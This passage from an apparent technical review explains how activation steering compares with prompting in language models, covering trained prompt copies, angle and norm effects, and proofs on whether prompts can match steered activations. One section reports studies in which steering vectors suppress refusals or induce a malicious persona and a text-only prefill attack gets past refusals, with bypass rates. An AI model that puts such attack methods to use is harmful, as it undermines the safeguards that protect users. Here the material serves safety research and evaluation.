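The rest probably reflects displacements that point in different directions at different tokens. An instruction to write a list may have to make a bullet more likely at the start of a line and a line break more likely at the end of an item. Suppose the two displacements are (3, 0) and (0, 3). A copy along the first axis reproduces the first displacement but none of the second. Along the diagonal, the closest match to each is (1.5, 1.5). Either way, half of the total squared displacement remains unexplained, and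 no other single direction does better. Heyman and Vandeputte found that activation matching barely reduced the error for several instruction types, as this explanation would predict. They suggest allowing several directions per layer but have not tested it.

An all-layer copy can partly avoid the limit because the changes from different layers add up. Two layers with different directions and strength functions could shift one token by (3, 0) and the other by (0, 3). This may be why all-layer copies generally do better than single-layer ones.

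On the formats that need no additional detail, the all-layer copy with output matching beat prompting in three of four models. In Gemma-2-2B, for instance, the copy scored 77.6 and the prompt 67.8. The exception was Gemma-2-9B, which follows prompts best, so prompting was harder to beat there.

Combining the single-layer copy with the prompt worked better than either alone, reaching 93.1 percent accuracy in Gemma-2-9B with almost no loss of coherence. In Mistral-7B, it raised accuracy from 61.8 to 85.5 percent, but coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5. The prompt can supply details such as the number of sections, while the added vector strengthens the model's tendency to comply. Constant vectors in all layers had almost no effect alone (19.0 percent), but with the prompt they reached 93.6 percent, slightly above the single-layer copy's 93.1. A good combined score is therefore not evidence that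 a vector reproduces the prompt.

All of these tests use single instructions. Heyman and Vandeputte say that the method is not yet a substitute for a full system prompt.

### Closeness to the prompted activations

To test how faithfully each method imitates a prompt, Heyman and Vandeputte compared its accumulated displacement with the prompt's:

relative error = ‖prompt's displacement − method's displacement‖ / ‖prompt's displacement‖

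An error of 0 means a perfect match, and a run without steering has an error of 1. If the prompt moves a token by (0, 4) and the method moves it by (0, 3), the error is 0.25. If the method moves it by (0, −1), the error is 1.25, which is worse than not steering it at all.

For comparison, they also measured the error between the activations produced by different instructions that ask for the same trait. On sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, the all-layer copy with activation matching was clearly closer to the prompted activations from layer 10 onward than equivalent prompts were to each other.

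This is a strong result, but the comparison favours the copy. Its training data came from five instructions for the trait, and its input does not indicate which one produced a given response, so the prediction with the lowest squared error is roughly the average over the five. An average is usually closer to each member of a group than the members are to each other. For example, if two instructions shift a token by (3, 1) and (3, −1), the shifts are 2 apart, but their average, (3, 0), is only 1 away from each. A fairer test would compare the copy with an instruction that was not used to train it.

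Single-layer methods had an error above 1 at the layer they steered, so they matched the prompt's changes less closely there than no steering would. Their error fell below 1 in later layers. With a single constant vector at layer 16, for instance, the changes at layer 26 had begun to vary from token to token much as the prompt's did.

The high error at the steered layer has at least two likely causes. A constant vector also moves tokens that the prompt barely affects, and the error on those tokens becomes very large when divided by the prompt's small displacement. For the activation-matched copy, training minimizes the summed error over all later layers, where activations and displacements are larger. This can improve the match at those layers while leaving a poor match at the steered layer.

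### Constant vectors in every layer

Constant vectors added in all layers also brought the activations close to the prompted ones. On trait scores, they were about as effective as the all-layer copy, and more effective in Llama-3.2-3B. This weakens the case that a steering method must set a separate strength for each token. The displacement a prompt produces varies by token, but the model can create much of that variation itself, because later layers respond differently to the same shift depending on the token and its context.

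Setting the steering strength separately for each token still seems useful in some settings. It improved the trait scores of every single-layer method trained with the same objective. On format instructions in Gemma-2-9B, the best all-layer constant method reached 50.4 percent, compared with 71.9 percent for the best method trained to copy the prompt. Constant steering in all layers also seemed more likely to become so strong that both coherence and the trait declined.

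Constant vectors sometimes do better, however. With output matching on AxBench, all-layer constant vectors scored 0.792 on Gemma-2-2B, while the copy scored 0.690. On Mistral-7B, constant vectors beat both the copy and the prompt on format instructions. The evidence suggests that token-specific strength is helpful, particularly when steering a single layer, but not required.

The vectors that the two all-layer methods learned for the same layer had low cosine similarity, even where both methods produced activations close to the prompted ones. A learned vector therefore doesn't show what the prompt does in that layer. Heyman and Vandeputte recommend studying the prompt's mechanism by copying its effect on one layer at a time while the prompt continues to act in all the others.

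### Changes of angle and changes of norm

A single strength also combines two effects, because adding a vector changes both an activation's direction and its norm. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separated these effects in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*. They measured direction with the concept score, the cosine between the activation and a steering vector s of length 1. They tested seven models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, steering each at a single layer.

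Take s = (0, 1) and add 4s to an activation of (3, 0). The result is (3, 4), with a concept score of 0.8. Adding the same 4s to (6, 0) gives (6, 4), with a concept score of only 0.55. The same vector turns a long activation less than a short one. To reach a chosen concept score γ from an activation with norm r and concept score c, the strength has to be

α = r (γ √(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

For γ = 0.8, this gives 4 for (3, 0) and 8 for (6, 0). An activation at (3, 6) is already past the target, so it gets −2, which moves it back to (3, 4).

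Like Heyman and Vandeputte's copy, this formula sets a separate strength for each token. But it does so to give every token the same concept score, while the copy preserves the prompt's uneven pattern. Heyman and Vandeputte object to earlier methods that equalize the steering direction across tokens because those methods lose this pattern. Equal concept scores may be useful for controlling a model, but they don't imitate a prompt well.

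Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear classifiers on the full activations, on activations scaled to length 1 and on the norms alone to see where concept information lies. For sentiment in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 92.5, 92.4 and 53.4 percent, respectively. The norms alone gave results close to chance in every model and dataset, so nearly all the usable information about these concepts is in the direction of the activations.

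The norm can still affect text quality. Aparin and Gaintseva fixed the concept score and either kept each activation's original norm or raised it by 20 percent. They measured damage with perplexity, which rises as a model assigns lower probability to ordinary text. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's, and the average change on the target task in percentage points.

| Concept score | Perplexity, same norm | Perplexity, norm +20% | Task change, same norm | Task change, norm +20% |
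|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At a concept score of 0.7, the larger norm nearly halves the perplexity, but a model with 83 times its normal perplexity is badly damaged in either case. At 0.3, where steering already brings most of the benefit, the norm makes almost no difference. It is therefore better to choose a moderate angle first and adjust the norm only if a task requires stronger steering.

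Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a fixed norm leaves too little room for other information in the activation. The geometry fits this explanation. Suppose an activation starts perpendicular to s and has to reach a concept score of 0.7. If its norm stays the same, the part perpendicular to s shrinks to 71 percent of its original length. If its norm grows by 20 percent, that part keeps 86 percent of its length. Plain addition keeps the full length, and the norm grows by 40 percent.

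These results mean that a raw strength α is hard to transfer between models or tokens. At the steered layer, norms at the last prompt token typically varied across texts by 6 to 9 percent in the Llama and Qwen models but by 53 percent in Gemma, so the same α would turn Gemma's activations by angles that vary much more from text to text. Reporting the resulting angle and norm would make steering experiments easier to compare. Splitting the displacements caused by prompts into changes in angle and norm would also be informative, but Aparin and Gaintseva did not do this.

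*DIAL* (2026), a preprint from October 2026, trains a method to adjust direction, strength and norm for each token. It learns from the model's outputs at several levels of obedience to an instruction. At level α, the target probability of each next token is proportional to

(probability without the instruction)^(1−α) × (probability with the instruction)^α

Suppose the next word must be "thou" or "you", and an instruction to write like Shakespeare raises the probability of "thou" from 0.2 to 0.8. Level 1 reproduces the 0.8, level 0.5 gives 0.5, and level 2 gives 0.98. A user can therefore choose an effect weaker or stronger than the prompt's, and training includes targets for the levels in between. Heyman and Vandeputte's copies can also vary in strength, but they are trained only on prompts at full strength.

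For each token, *DIAL* computes a direction and a threshold. If the activation's projection onto the direction is below the threshold, the method raises the projection to the threshold; otherwise it leaves the activation unchanged. A learned weight also controls how much of the resulting change in norm to keep. Persona scores rose with the chosen level, and adding the method to a prompt improved compliance with instructions that a program can check. The learned norm weights differed between model families, so a rule for the norm that works in one family may not work in another.

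## Mathematical limits on matching a prompt with a steering vector

Heyman and Vandeputte's trained copies came close to a prompt's activations without matching them exactly. Two preprints from 2026 examine whether an exact match is possible. Zhu and Zhu start from a prompt and prove that changing one existing token can give an attention head the same output for one later token as adding a prompt token. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, start from a steering vector and prove that the steered activation almost never equals one that a prompt could produce. These results can both be true because Zhu and Zhu match only one head's output, while Mishra and colleagues look for a prompt that matches an entire activation.

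### Merging two tokens into one

An attention head outputs a weighted average of values. Suppose the last token of the input has attention weight 1 and value 2, and an added prompt token has weight 3 and value 6. Together they contribute 1 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 20 to the numerator of the average and 4 to the denominator. A single token with weight 4 and value 5 contributes the same 20 and 4, so replacing the two tokens with this one leaves the head's output unchanged, whatever the other tokens contribute.

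To have the same effect as the prompt token, steering has to change the input token's value from 2 to 5 and its weight from 1 to 4. The value and the key that sets the weight come from the same activation, so a change that corrects the value will usually give the wrong weight.

Zhu and Zhu's proof therefore requires a direction z that changes the attention weight but not the value. The value matrix must map z to zero, and the key that z produces must have a nonzero dot product with the query. This is a mild condition for a single head. A value has far fewer dimensions than an activation, so many directions in the residual stream have no effect on it.

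Take activations with two coordinates, where the first is the value and the second is the key. With a query of 1 and one-dimensional keys, the weight is exp(key). The input token is (2, 0), and the prompt token is (6, 1.099), because exp(1.099) is 3. The merged token is (5, 1.386), because exp(1.386) is 4. The required steering vector is thus (3, 1.386). In general,

r = s (h_p − h_t) + c z

where h_t and h_p are the activations of the input token and the prompt token, and s is the prompt token's share of the attention the two receive. The number c is set so that the new weight equals the sum of the old ones. Here s is 3/4, which gives (3, 0.824), and z = (0, 1) supplies the missing 0.562.

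This vector depends on the prompt, the token it replaces and the query, whereas a difference in means is computed once and reused for every input.

### Later queries, longer prompts and several heads

Suppose the context also contains a third token whose key and value are both 0. At a query of 1, the prompted and steered outputs are both 20/5 = 4. At a query of 2, the prompt token's weight rises to 9 and the input token's stays at 1, so the prompted output is 56/11, or about 5.09. The steered token's weight rises to 16 while its value stays at 5, so the steered output is 80/17, or about 4.71, and the vector that matched the prompt exactly at the first query no longer does.

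The match is guaranteed to hold for a different query if two ratios stay the same: the prompt token's weight relative to the original input token's, and the steered token's weight relative to its weight before steering. In a head with 128-dimensional queries, this lets the query vary freely in 126 or 127 dimensions. The condition is still restrictive because the remaining directions include the one that determines how much attention a token gives the prompt, and tokens differ in how much they give. For queries outside the matching set, the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from it, so similar queries still get similar outputs.

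Each additional prompt token adds another ratio that must stay fixed. Replacing a 20-token prompt by steering one token can use up 21 of the 128 dimensions. Replacing a 127-token prompt can use up all of them, leaving a guaranteed match only at the original query. Steering more tokens with the same vector does not make the match more robust. It also uses up dimensions, since the steered tokens' weights relative to one another must stay fixed too.

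A layer also has many heads, all of which read the same steered activation. Zhu and Zhu construct a case with two heads where no single vector works for both. The first head uses x as the value and y as the key of an activation (x, y), and these roles are swapped in the second. The prompt makes both heads output −0.42. Steering can produce this output in either head alone, but lowering x, the first head's value, also reduces the token's attention weight in the second. Steering can't make the two outputs equal at any number below about −0.28.

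In other cases the heads' errors cancel when the layer adds up their contributions, so the layer's output can match even if no individual head does. Matching the whole attention output for one later token gives one equation per coordinate of the steering vector, so a solution may exist. Each further token adds the same number of equations but no unknowns, so it would be a coincidence if one vector matched a prompt exactly for a whole answer.

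The proofs also leave out position encoding and normalization and hold the other activations fixed, so Zhu and Zhu do not claim to match a prompt across all layers.

They tested the geometry in OLMo 3 7B's full attention computation, including position encoding and normalization, using 100 examples. In one test, they fitted a vector to imitate a four-token prompt by steering one input token and three generated ones, then disturbed the query. The error was very small inside the matching set and grew with distance from it. In a separate comparison, longer prompts and more steered tokens also tended to produce larger errors. This supports the predicted pattern, but artificial disturbances do not show how far queries in ordinary text stray from the matching set, which would determine how long a single vector remains a good substitute.

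Zhu and Zhu also solved for a vector that imitates a safety prompt across all heads at the first generated token, and compared it with the difference in means. The cosine similarity was positive at every layer they evaluated. They call the two directions "highly correlated" in the main text but claim only partial alignment in the appendix, which is the safer description.

### Context as a change of weights

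In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) express the effect of context as a low-rank change to a model's weights instead of its activations. Take a block with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward part whose first weight matrix is W. Let a be the attention layer's output for a token without the context, and a + δ its output with the context. Then W(a + δ) = (W + ΔW)a if ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖². For example, if W is the identity matrix, a = (2, 0) and δ = (0, 1), then adding ΔW to W adds half of the first coordinate to the second, which turns (2, 0) into (2, 1). This equation applies to a single block and a given token, and a must be nonzero. Since ΔW depends on both a and δ, each token generally needs its own update, so a prompt is not equivalent to one fixed edit of the weights. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025)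 extends the result to other blocks and token positions, with an added change to the last layer's biases, but leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work.

### Steering only at the start of an answer

A prompt acts through the initial context, where later tokens can read it. Zhu and Zhu asked whether steering could work the same way. Their method, Prefix Steering, adds a difference-in-means vector at the final prompt token, or at a few positions starting there, and then stops, whereas full steering keeps adding the vector until the end of the answer.

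The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. Three tasks measured refusal of harmful requests, positive sentiment and politeness. In the other two, the model solved a maths problem and had to give its final answer either in a box or in plain text. To check whether steering made the models less capable, the experiments measured accuracy on the maths problems or, for the first three tasks, on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. All the experiments were run with both plain addition and a method that sets the angle between the activation and the steering direction without changing the activation's norm.

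Steering a single token often retained much of the control that full steering achieved, with less damage to accuracy. On the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, steering five tokens gave stronger control than steering one but reduced accuracy somewhat. Full steering sometimes gave the strongest control. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering did better on refusal and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the plain-text instruction has to override models' existing tendency to box mathematical answers.

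Part of the advantage of short steering may come from how they chose the steering strength. For plain addition, they tried only 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average activation norm, and kept the strength that gave the most control while retaining at least 80 percent of the unsteered accuracy. If full steering worked best at 0.3, this search would have missed it. Repeated additions can accumulate, so full steering could well need finer tuning than a single addition. Testing more strengths between these values would show how much of the difference is due to duration.

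Stronger steering can partly make up for steering fewer tokens. Suppose two tokens receive a quarter and three quarters of the attention, and full steering adds a vector to both at strength λ. Steering only the first token at 4λ adds the same amount to the head's output if the attention weights do not change. With 128 equally weighted tokens, steering only one would require 128 times the strength. In OLMo 3 7B, this scaling rule gave the strength with the smallest attention error among those tested. Zhu and Zhu did not use it to set the strength for behaviour, partly because closely matching full steering could also reproduce the loss of accuracy that full steering causes.

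How the effect lasts after steering stops is still unclear. In one example, steering the final prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further intervention. The opening word alone may have led to the rest of the refusal, but the steered token's altered keys and values also remain available to later tokens, just as a prompt's do. The results on answer format are harder to attribute to an opening word because the answer comes after the reasoning, though the reasoning text could still carry the effect. Zhu and Zhu's experiments do not separate these explanations, but feeding the text from a steered run into an unsteered model would.

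### Vectors trained for prompt tokens

In the peer-reviewed conference paper *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors specifically for use on prompt tokens. The best general choice was to steer the first two and last two prompt tokens, then let the model generate its answer without steering. On ten AxBench concepts, steering every prompt token expressed the concept most strongly but made the answers worse, which led to the lowest overall scores.

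They also trained the strength together with the direction, so users do not have to search for a strength for every concept. In their theory, as models get wider, the learning rate for the strength should rise in proportion to the square root of the width, while the rate for the direction should fall by the same factor.

The table compares prompting with vectors trained this way on preferences between responses. The first three rows give the overall AxBench score. The next four give accuracy on a shortened version of GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, while the model is also supposed to express an unrelated concept. The last three give the AxBench score on the same arithmetic prompts, which average about 1,000 tokens.

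| Measure and method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench, prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| AxBench, full steering | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| AxBench, four prompt tokens | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |
| Arithmetic, unsteered | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Arithmetic, prompting | 61.0% | 88.6% | 93.4% |
| Arithmetic, full steering | 5.6% | 4.2% | 6.9% |
| Arithmetic, four prompt tokens | 50.3% | 66.8% | 79.2% |
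| Long prompts, prompting | 1.03 | 1.33 | 1.47 |
| Long prompts, full steering | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Long prompts, four prompt tokens | 0.39 | 0.58 | 1.08 |

Full steering almost eliminates the models' ability to do arithmetic. Steering four tokens preserves most of that ability but still lowers scores by 18 to 29 points, and prompting lowers them less in every model. This agrees with Zhu and Zhu's finding that continuous steering is often unnecessary and harmful, and the method used here did not rely on a coarse search for each vector's strength.

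On long prompts, the four-token method scores well below full steering in the two smaller models, probably because four tokens receive a smaller share of attention among a thousand others. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the four-token method scores higher than full steering, which keeps degrading the text.

Bao and colleagues report that a vector made for full steering cannot be moved directly to the prompt tokens, because the best directions for the two uses differ. Zhu and Zhu, however, got good results reusing ordinary difference-in-means vectors. The tasks may explain the discrepancy. Whether to refuse, or how to format an answer, may be determined near the start, but AxBench requires the model to work a concept into an answer about something else.

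When the user's request told the model to avoid the concept, prompting was the easiest method to override. Full steering at its trained strength was the hardest to override, but it greatly reduced the model's general ability. Steering four tokens gave a better balance between resisting the request and preserving general ability.

### Injectivity and the three theorems

The opposite question is whether some prompt could produce the activations that steering creates. Mishra and colleagues base their answer on a result in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), which is that, for almost all possible weights, two different prompts give different activations at their last token. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs.

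The proof treats activations as functions of the model's weights. If the feed-forward layers use suitable functions, such as GELU, the squared distance between two prompts' activations is analytic, a strong form of smoothness. An analytic function that is not zero everywhere can be zero only on a set with no volume. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and two prompts give the activations 2w and w². These are equal only when w is 0 or 2, and a random w will almost surely be neither. The two prompts' activations will almost surely still differ after a finite number of training steps.

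In principle, an activation therefore identifies the prompt that produced it, but only for inputs made of real tokens. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are not strictly invertible, because attention, normalization and the feed-forward layers can all map different vectors to the same result.

A function is surjective if every possible output comes from some input. Mishra and colleagues prove three theorems about how steered activations miss the set that prompts can reach:

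- If the weights and the steering vector are random, the steered activation of one prompt equals the ordinary activation of another with probability zero.
- The same is true if the vector is a difference in means computed from the model's own activations, with at least two prompts in each contrasting set.
- If someone chooses a vector that forces a match at one token, and adds it at the next token too, the activations there almost surely differ.

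The second theorem requires two prompts per set because a match is certain with only one. If the sets contain one prompt each, x and y, the steering vector is x's activation minus y's, and adding it to y's activation gives exactly x's. With a second prompt in each set, the probability of an exact match falls to zero, even if the added prompts are paraphrases that hardly change the vector.

The proof of the second theorem also assumes that no token position holds the same token in every prompt of a contrasting set. Prompts in a chat format usually violate this assumption because they begin and end with the same formatting tokens, although Mishra and colleagues say it holds for all practical sets. The theorem can probably be repaired, because in the simplest case the proof considers, identical final tokens make the steering vector zero, so they cannot cause a match.

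### Zero probability and near matches

There are only countably many prompts, and finitely many that fit in a model's context, while activations form a continuous space. The activations that prompts can produce therefore have no volume in that space, and a random vector matches one with probability zero. It can still be close to one, just as a random real number is almost never an integer but is always within 0.5 of one. The first theorem follows almost directly from this countability. The second is harder to prove because the vector comes from the model itself, but its conclusion is similar.

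Neither theorem gives the distance between a steered activation and the nearest one that a prompt can produce. Even a random vector too small to change any word of the output would also move the activation to one that no prompt can produce.

Counting prompts also does not settle how close a prompt's activation can come to a steered one. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10^5107 prompts of 1,000 tokens, far more than the 10^4096 cells made by dividing each of an activation's 4,096 coordinates into ten intervals. A shortage of prompts therefore cannot rule out a near match, but one may still not exist, because the prompts' activations are not spread evenly over the cells.

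Heyman and Vandeputte trained steering to copy a prompt's effect, and in their best result the steered activations came close to the prompted ones. Steering with an ordinary difference in means may leave them much further apart.

Computers also store activations with limited precision, so exact matches are possible in practice. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not cover models with rounded weights and activations, though a 4-bit version of Llama behaved similarly in their experiments.

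A prompt can produce the same behaviour as a steering vector without even nearly matching its activations. If a model always picks the most probable token, scores of 5.0 and 3.0 for two candidate tokens lead to the same choice as scores of 4.2 and 3.5. Whole regions of activations therefore produce identical text. The paper's theorems cover only exact activations, so they do not establish the claim in one of its captions that steered behaviour "is not exhibited by any real prompt".

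### Two searches for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three small chat models (0.5 to 1 billion parameters) from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used one vector that suppresses refusal and one that gives the model a malicious persona, with ten test prompts for each.

The first search used SipIt, an algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries tokens from the vocabulary one by one at the first position until one reproduces the activation there, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. SipIt recovered the prompts from ordinary activations in all three models, and the correct token's activation was at a distance close to zero from the target. With steered activations, it failed at the first token every time because even the nearest candidate's activation was far from the target.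 The paper plots these distances but does not list them.

Failure at the first token is expected. No tokens precede it, so it can have only one activation for each vocabulary entry, and adding a steering vector to one of these activations is unlikely to produce another. The search also assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original, which excludes the most natural candidate, the original request with an instruction in front.

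When Mishra and colleagues took the nearest token at each position anyway, they usually recovered the original prompt, even at high steering strengths, and the model answered it as if unsteered. This shows that the steered activations were still closer to those of the original prompt than to those of the alternatives SipIt tried. This result provides little evidence about longer prompts.

The second search allowed longer prompts. Mishra and colleagues placed 1 to 64 demonstrations of compliance with harmful requests before a test request, then compared the resulting activations with the steered ones at the tokens of the request and of a steered response. In Llama, the distance between the two sets of activations was smallest with no demonstrations and grew as more were added, although the model refused less often with 32 or 64. In the other models, the distance stayed roughly flat or rose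 slightly. The researchers conclude that demonstrations and steering reach a similar result by different means.

Distance alone is weak evidence for this claim, though it may still be right. Suppose steering moves an activation by (0, 4) and a prompt moves it by (6, 4). The unprompted activation is 4 away from the steered one, and the prompted activation is 6 away, even though the prompt reproduces the whole effect along the steering direction. Harmless demonstrations of the same length would show how much the extra text alone moves the activation, and projections onto the steering vector would show whether the activation had moved in the steering direction.

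In smaller trials, Mishra and colleagues tried automatic prompt optimization, trained soft prompts and a direct instruction to copy the steered response. None reproduced the steered activations. In the copying test, Llama wrote the steered text word for word, but its activations still differed from the steered ones. This shows that activations can differ even when the output is identical, although copying supplied text is not the same as producing it unaided.

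### Steering results as evidence about prompts

Successful steering shows that a model can produce a behaviour when someone alters its activations. Safety researchers sometimes take this as a sign that the model's training is fragile and infer that a suitable prompt could have the same effect, an inference that Mishra and colleagues are right to reject. Steering is a direct risk for open models, which anyone can modify, but a user who can only send text to a closed model cannot steer it this way. The theorems do not rule out a prompt that elicits the behaviour, however, because a prompt can do so without matching the steering vector exactly.

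A comparison by Mishra and colleagues illustrates both points. They gave several models 572 harmful requests with no attack, with a text-only attack that fixes how the answer begins, and with steering, then counted the answers that contained no standard refusal phrase.

| Model | No attack | Text-only attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 48% | 77% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4% | 93% | 99% |
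| Llama-3-8B with adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91% |

In the standard Llama model, text alone was nearly as effective as steering, although the two almost surely produce different activations. Adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks on its activations during training, stopped the text-only attack but not steering. This was only one text-only attack, so another prompt might succeed against that model. The scoring is also crude, because an answer can avoid the usual refusal phrases without giving harmful help.

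Mishra and colleagues recommend that evaluations report vulnerability to prompts and vulnerability to steering separately. A successful steering attack is still a good reason to search for a prompt with the same effect. The search should compare what the model writes when prompted with what it writes when steered, because a prompt can succeed without bringing the activations closer to the steered ones.

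## Experiments that vary demonstrations and steering strength together

Prompts and steering vectors rarely produce the same activations, but their effects can be compared by how much each changes the probability of an answer. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025, presented at ICML 2026), Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues varied both the number of demonstrations and the steering strength. A formula with four fitted numbers closely predicted the combined effect. They interpret this result in terms of belief, meaning the probability a model assigns to a concept. In this interpretation, demonstrations are evidence for the concept, and steering changes how probable the concept was before any evidence.

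### Prior odds and evidence

If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.8 and the only other answer 0.2, the odds of the first answer are 4 to 1, and its log odds are the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Log odds of zero mean both answers are equally likely.

Let c be a latent concept, an unstated pattern that would explain the answers in a prompt, such as a persona with a particular trait. Let c′ be the alternative and x the demonstrations. Bayes' rule then says

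log odds of c given x = log prior odds of c + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The last term is the evidence, which measures how much better c explains the demonstrations than c′ does.

In these experiments, every demonstration gives the answer that c predicts. If each counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to their number, N. Earlier studies found that predictions improve more slowly, following a power law, so Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues multiply the evidence by N^(−α), which leaves g N^(1−α). With α = 0.5, it takes four times as many demonstrations to double the evidence. This adjustment comes from observed behaviour, since Bayes' rule alone, under the same assumptions, would give α = 0.

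For steering, they assume that a linear classifier can read the log odds of c from an activation h as w · h plus a constant. Adding m times a steering vector d raises this by m (w · d), whatever h was. A shift that is the same for every input has the same effect as a change in the prior odds. Writing a for w · d gives the full formula:

log odds = a m + b + g N^(1−α)

Here b is the log prior odds without steering. The steering strength is m, which earlier formulas called α, while α is now the discount. The standard sigmoid turns the result into a probability:

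p = 1 / (1 + exp(−log odds))

The paper also gives a version with an extra minus sign, which is correct only under the unusual definition of the sigmoid in its appendix. With the standard sigmoid, that version would make the probability fall as the number of demonstrations grows.

### Crossover points

The crossover N* is the number of demonstrations at which c becomes as probable as c′. Setting the log odds to zero gives g N^(1−α) = −(a m + b), so

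N* = [−(a m + b) / g]^(1/(1−α))

If a m + b is already positive, the model favours c without any demonstrations.

As an illustration with made-up values, let a = 1, b = −4, g = 1 and α = 0.5. The log odds are then m − 4 + √N, and the crossover N* is (4 − m)². Without steering, the crossover comes at 16 demonstrations. Steering towards the concept at m = 1 lowers it by 7, to 9, and steering away at m = −1 raises it by 9, to 25. The effects of steering and demonstrations add in log odds, but one unit of steering does not replace a fixed number of demonstrations, because each further demonstration adds less evidence than the one before.

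The table gives the probability of the answer that fits the concept.

| Demonstrations | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| 9 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| 25 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% |
| 64 | 95.3% | 98.2% | 99.3% |

Each step to the right adds 1 to the log odds. Going from m = 0 to m = 1 raises the probability by 3 percentage points with no demonstrations, 23 with 16 demonstrations and 1 with 64. The sigmoid is steepest where the two answers are equally likely and nearly flat at both ends, so a smooth change in log odds can produce a sudden change in behaviour.

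Larger coefficients make the change more sudden. Multiplying a, b and g by 5 doesn't move any crossover, but with 16 demonstrations, going from m = −1 to m = 1 raises the probability from 0.7 to 99.3 percent, instead of from 26.9 to 73.1. If the model always gives its most probable answer, the output switches completely at the crossover, even when the probability has only moved from 49 to 51 percent.

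Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues call the regions on either side of the crossover "phases" and point out that the boundary between them matters for safety. In the example, someone who tested the model without demonstrations would see steering raise the probability of an unwanted answer from 1.8 to 4.7 percent and might think it harmless. But the same steering reduces the number of demonstrations needed to make that answer the more likely one from 16 to 9.

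### Yes-or-no questionnaires

The main experiments used five questionnaires about antisocial personality traits and moral nihilism. Each demonstration paired a question with the yes-or-no answer that a person with the trait would give. The model then answered a new question, and the researchers recorded the probability it assigned to the answer that fitted the trait.

The researchers tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with weights compressed to 4 bits. They computed the steering vectors as differences in mean activations between single questions followed by opposite answers. In a preliminary search, steering worked best at layer 12 in Llama, layer 20 in Gemma and layer 14 in Qwen. They then tested every combination of 25 demonstration counts, from 0 to 128, and 33 steering strengths, from −10 to 10, averaging the results for each combination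 over 100 random sequences of demonstrations.

They fitted a, b, g and α separately for each model and questionnaire, using 29 of the strengths. In Llama, the correlation between predicted and observed probabilities averaged 0.98 over the five questionnaires, and the correlation for the crossover points was 0.97. In Qwen, the two correlations were 0.98 and 0.91, and in Gemma both were 0.97.

All of these are held-out predictions. The researchers set aside about three neighbouring strengths at a time, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing results. This guards against overfitting, but most of the predictions fall between strengths used in the fit. The correlations do not test whether the formula extends to new personas or longer lists of demonstrations. High correlations are also easier to reach when many of the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, because the formula only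 has to put each point on the right side of the boundary. The crossover results are therefore stronger evidence, although a correlation would not reveal predictions that were all too high by the same factor.

A stricter test of additivity would estimate the effect of steering from runs without demonstrations and the effect of demonstrations from runs without steering, then use both estimates to predict the results for every combination of the two. The fits here included data from runs that combined them.

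The formula also fit the results outside the main experiments. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.98, and the model adopted a persona after only a few demonstrations. For desirable traits such as openness, which models tend to express from the start, the correlation was 0.87. In another task, models classified the sentiment of financial news using three labels, which the demonstrations systematically swapped. The models needed many more demonstrations to follow the swapped labels, but the correlation was still 0.96.

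If the effects add in this way, combining a prompt with steering should often work better than using either alone, as Heyman and Vandeputte found with format instructions. But the experiments by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues included no instructions. The same formula may not apply to instructions, because they work partly through different attention heads from demonstrations.

### Breakdown at large strengths

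In the experiments, steering harder made the answer more probable only up to a limit, whereas the formula implies that it always does. In Llama, the formula fit the results at strengths up to about 3 for some questionnaires but only 1.5 for others. At much larger strengths, the probability moved towards 50 percent even after many demonstrations, so strong steering in favour of a persona could cancel their effect. The main results leave out the strengths at which this happened, so the high correlations don't cover them.

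Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in *Why Steering Works*, a preprint from a separate group. They steered Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B at the same layers, using one of the same traits along with other concepts. For each question, they measured the log odds of a prepared answer that expressed the concept against one that did not. The log odds rose roughly in proportion to steering strength at first, then levelled off.

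Their formula multiplies the effect of steering by a decay factor D(m), which is close to 1 for small strengths and falls towards 0 for large ones:

log odds = (a m + k) D(m) + b

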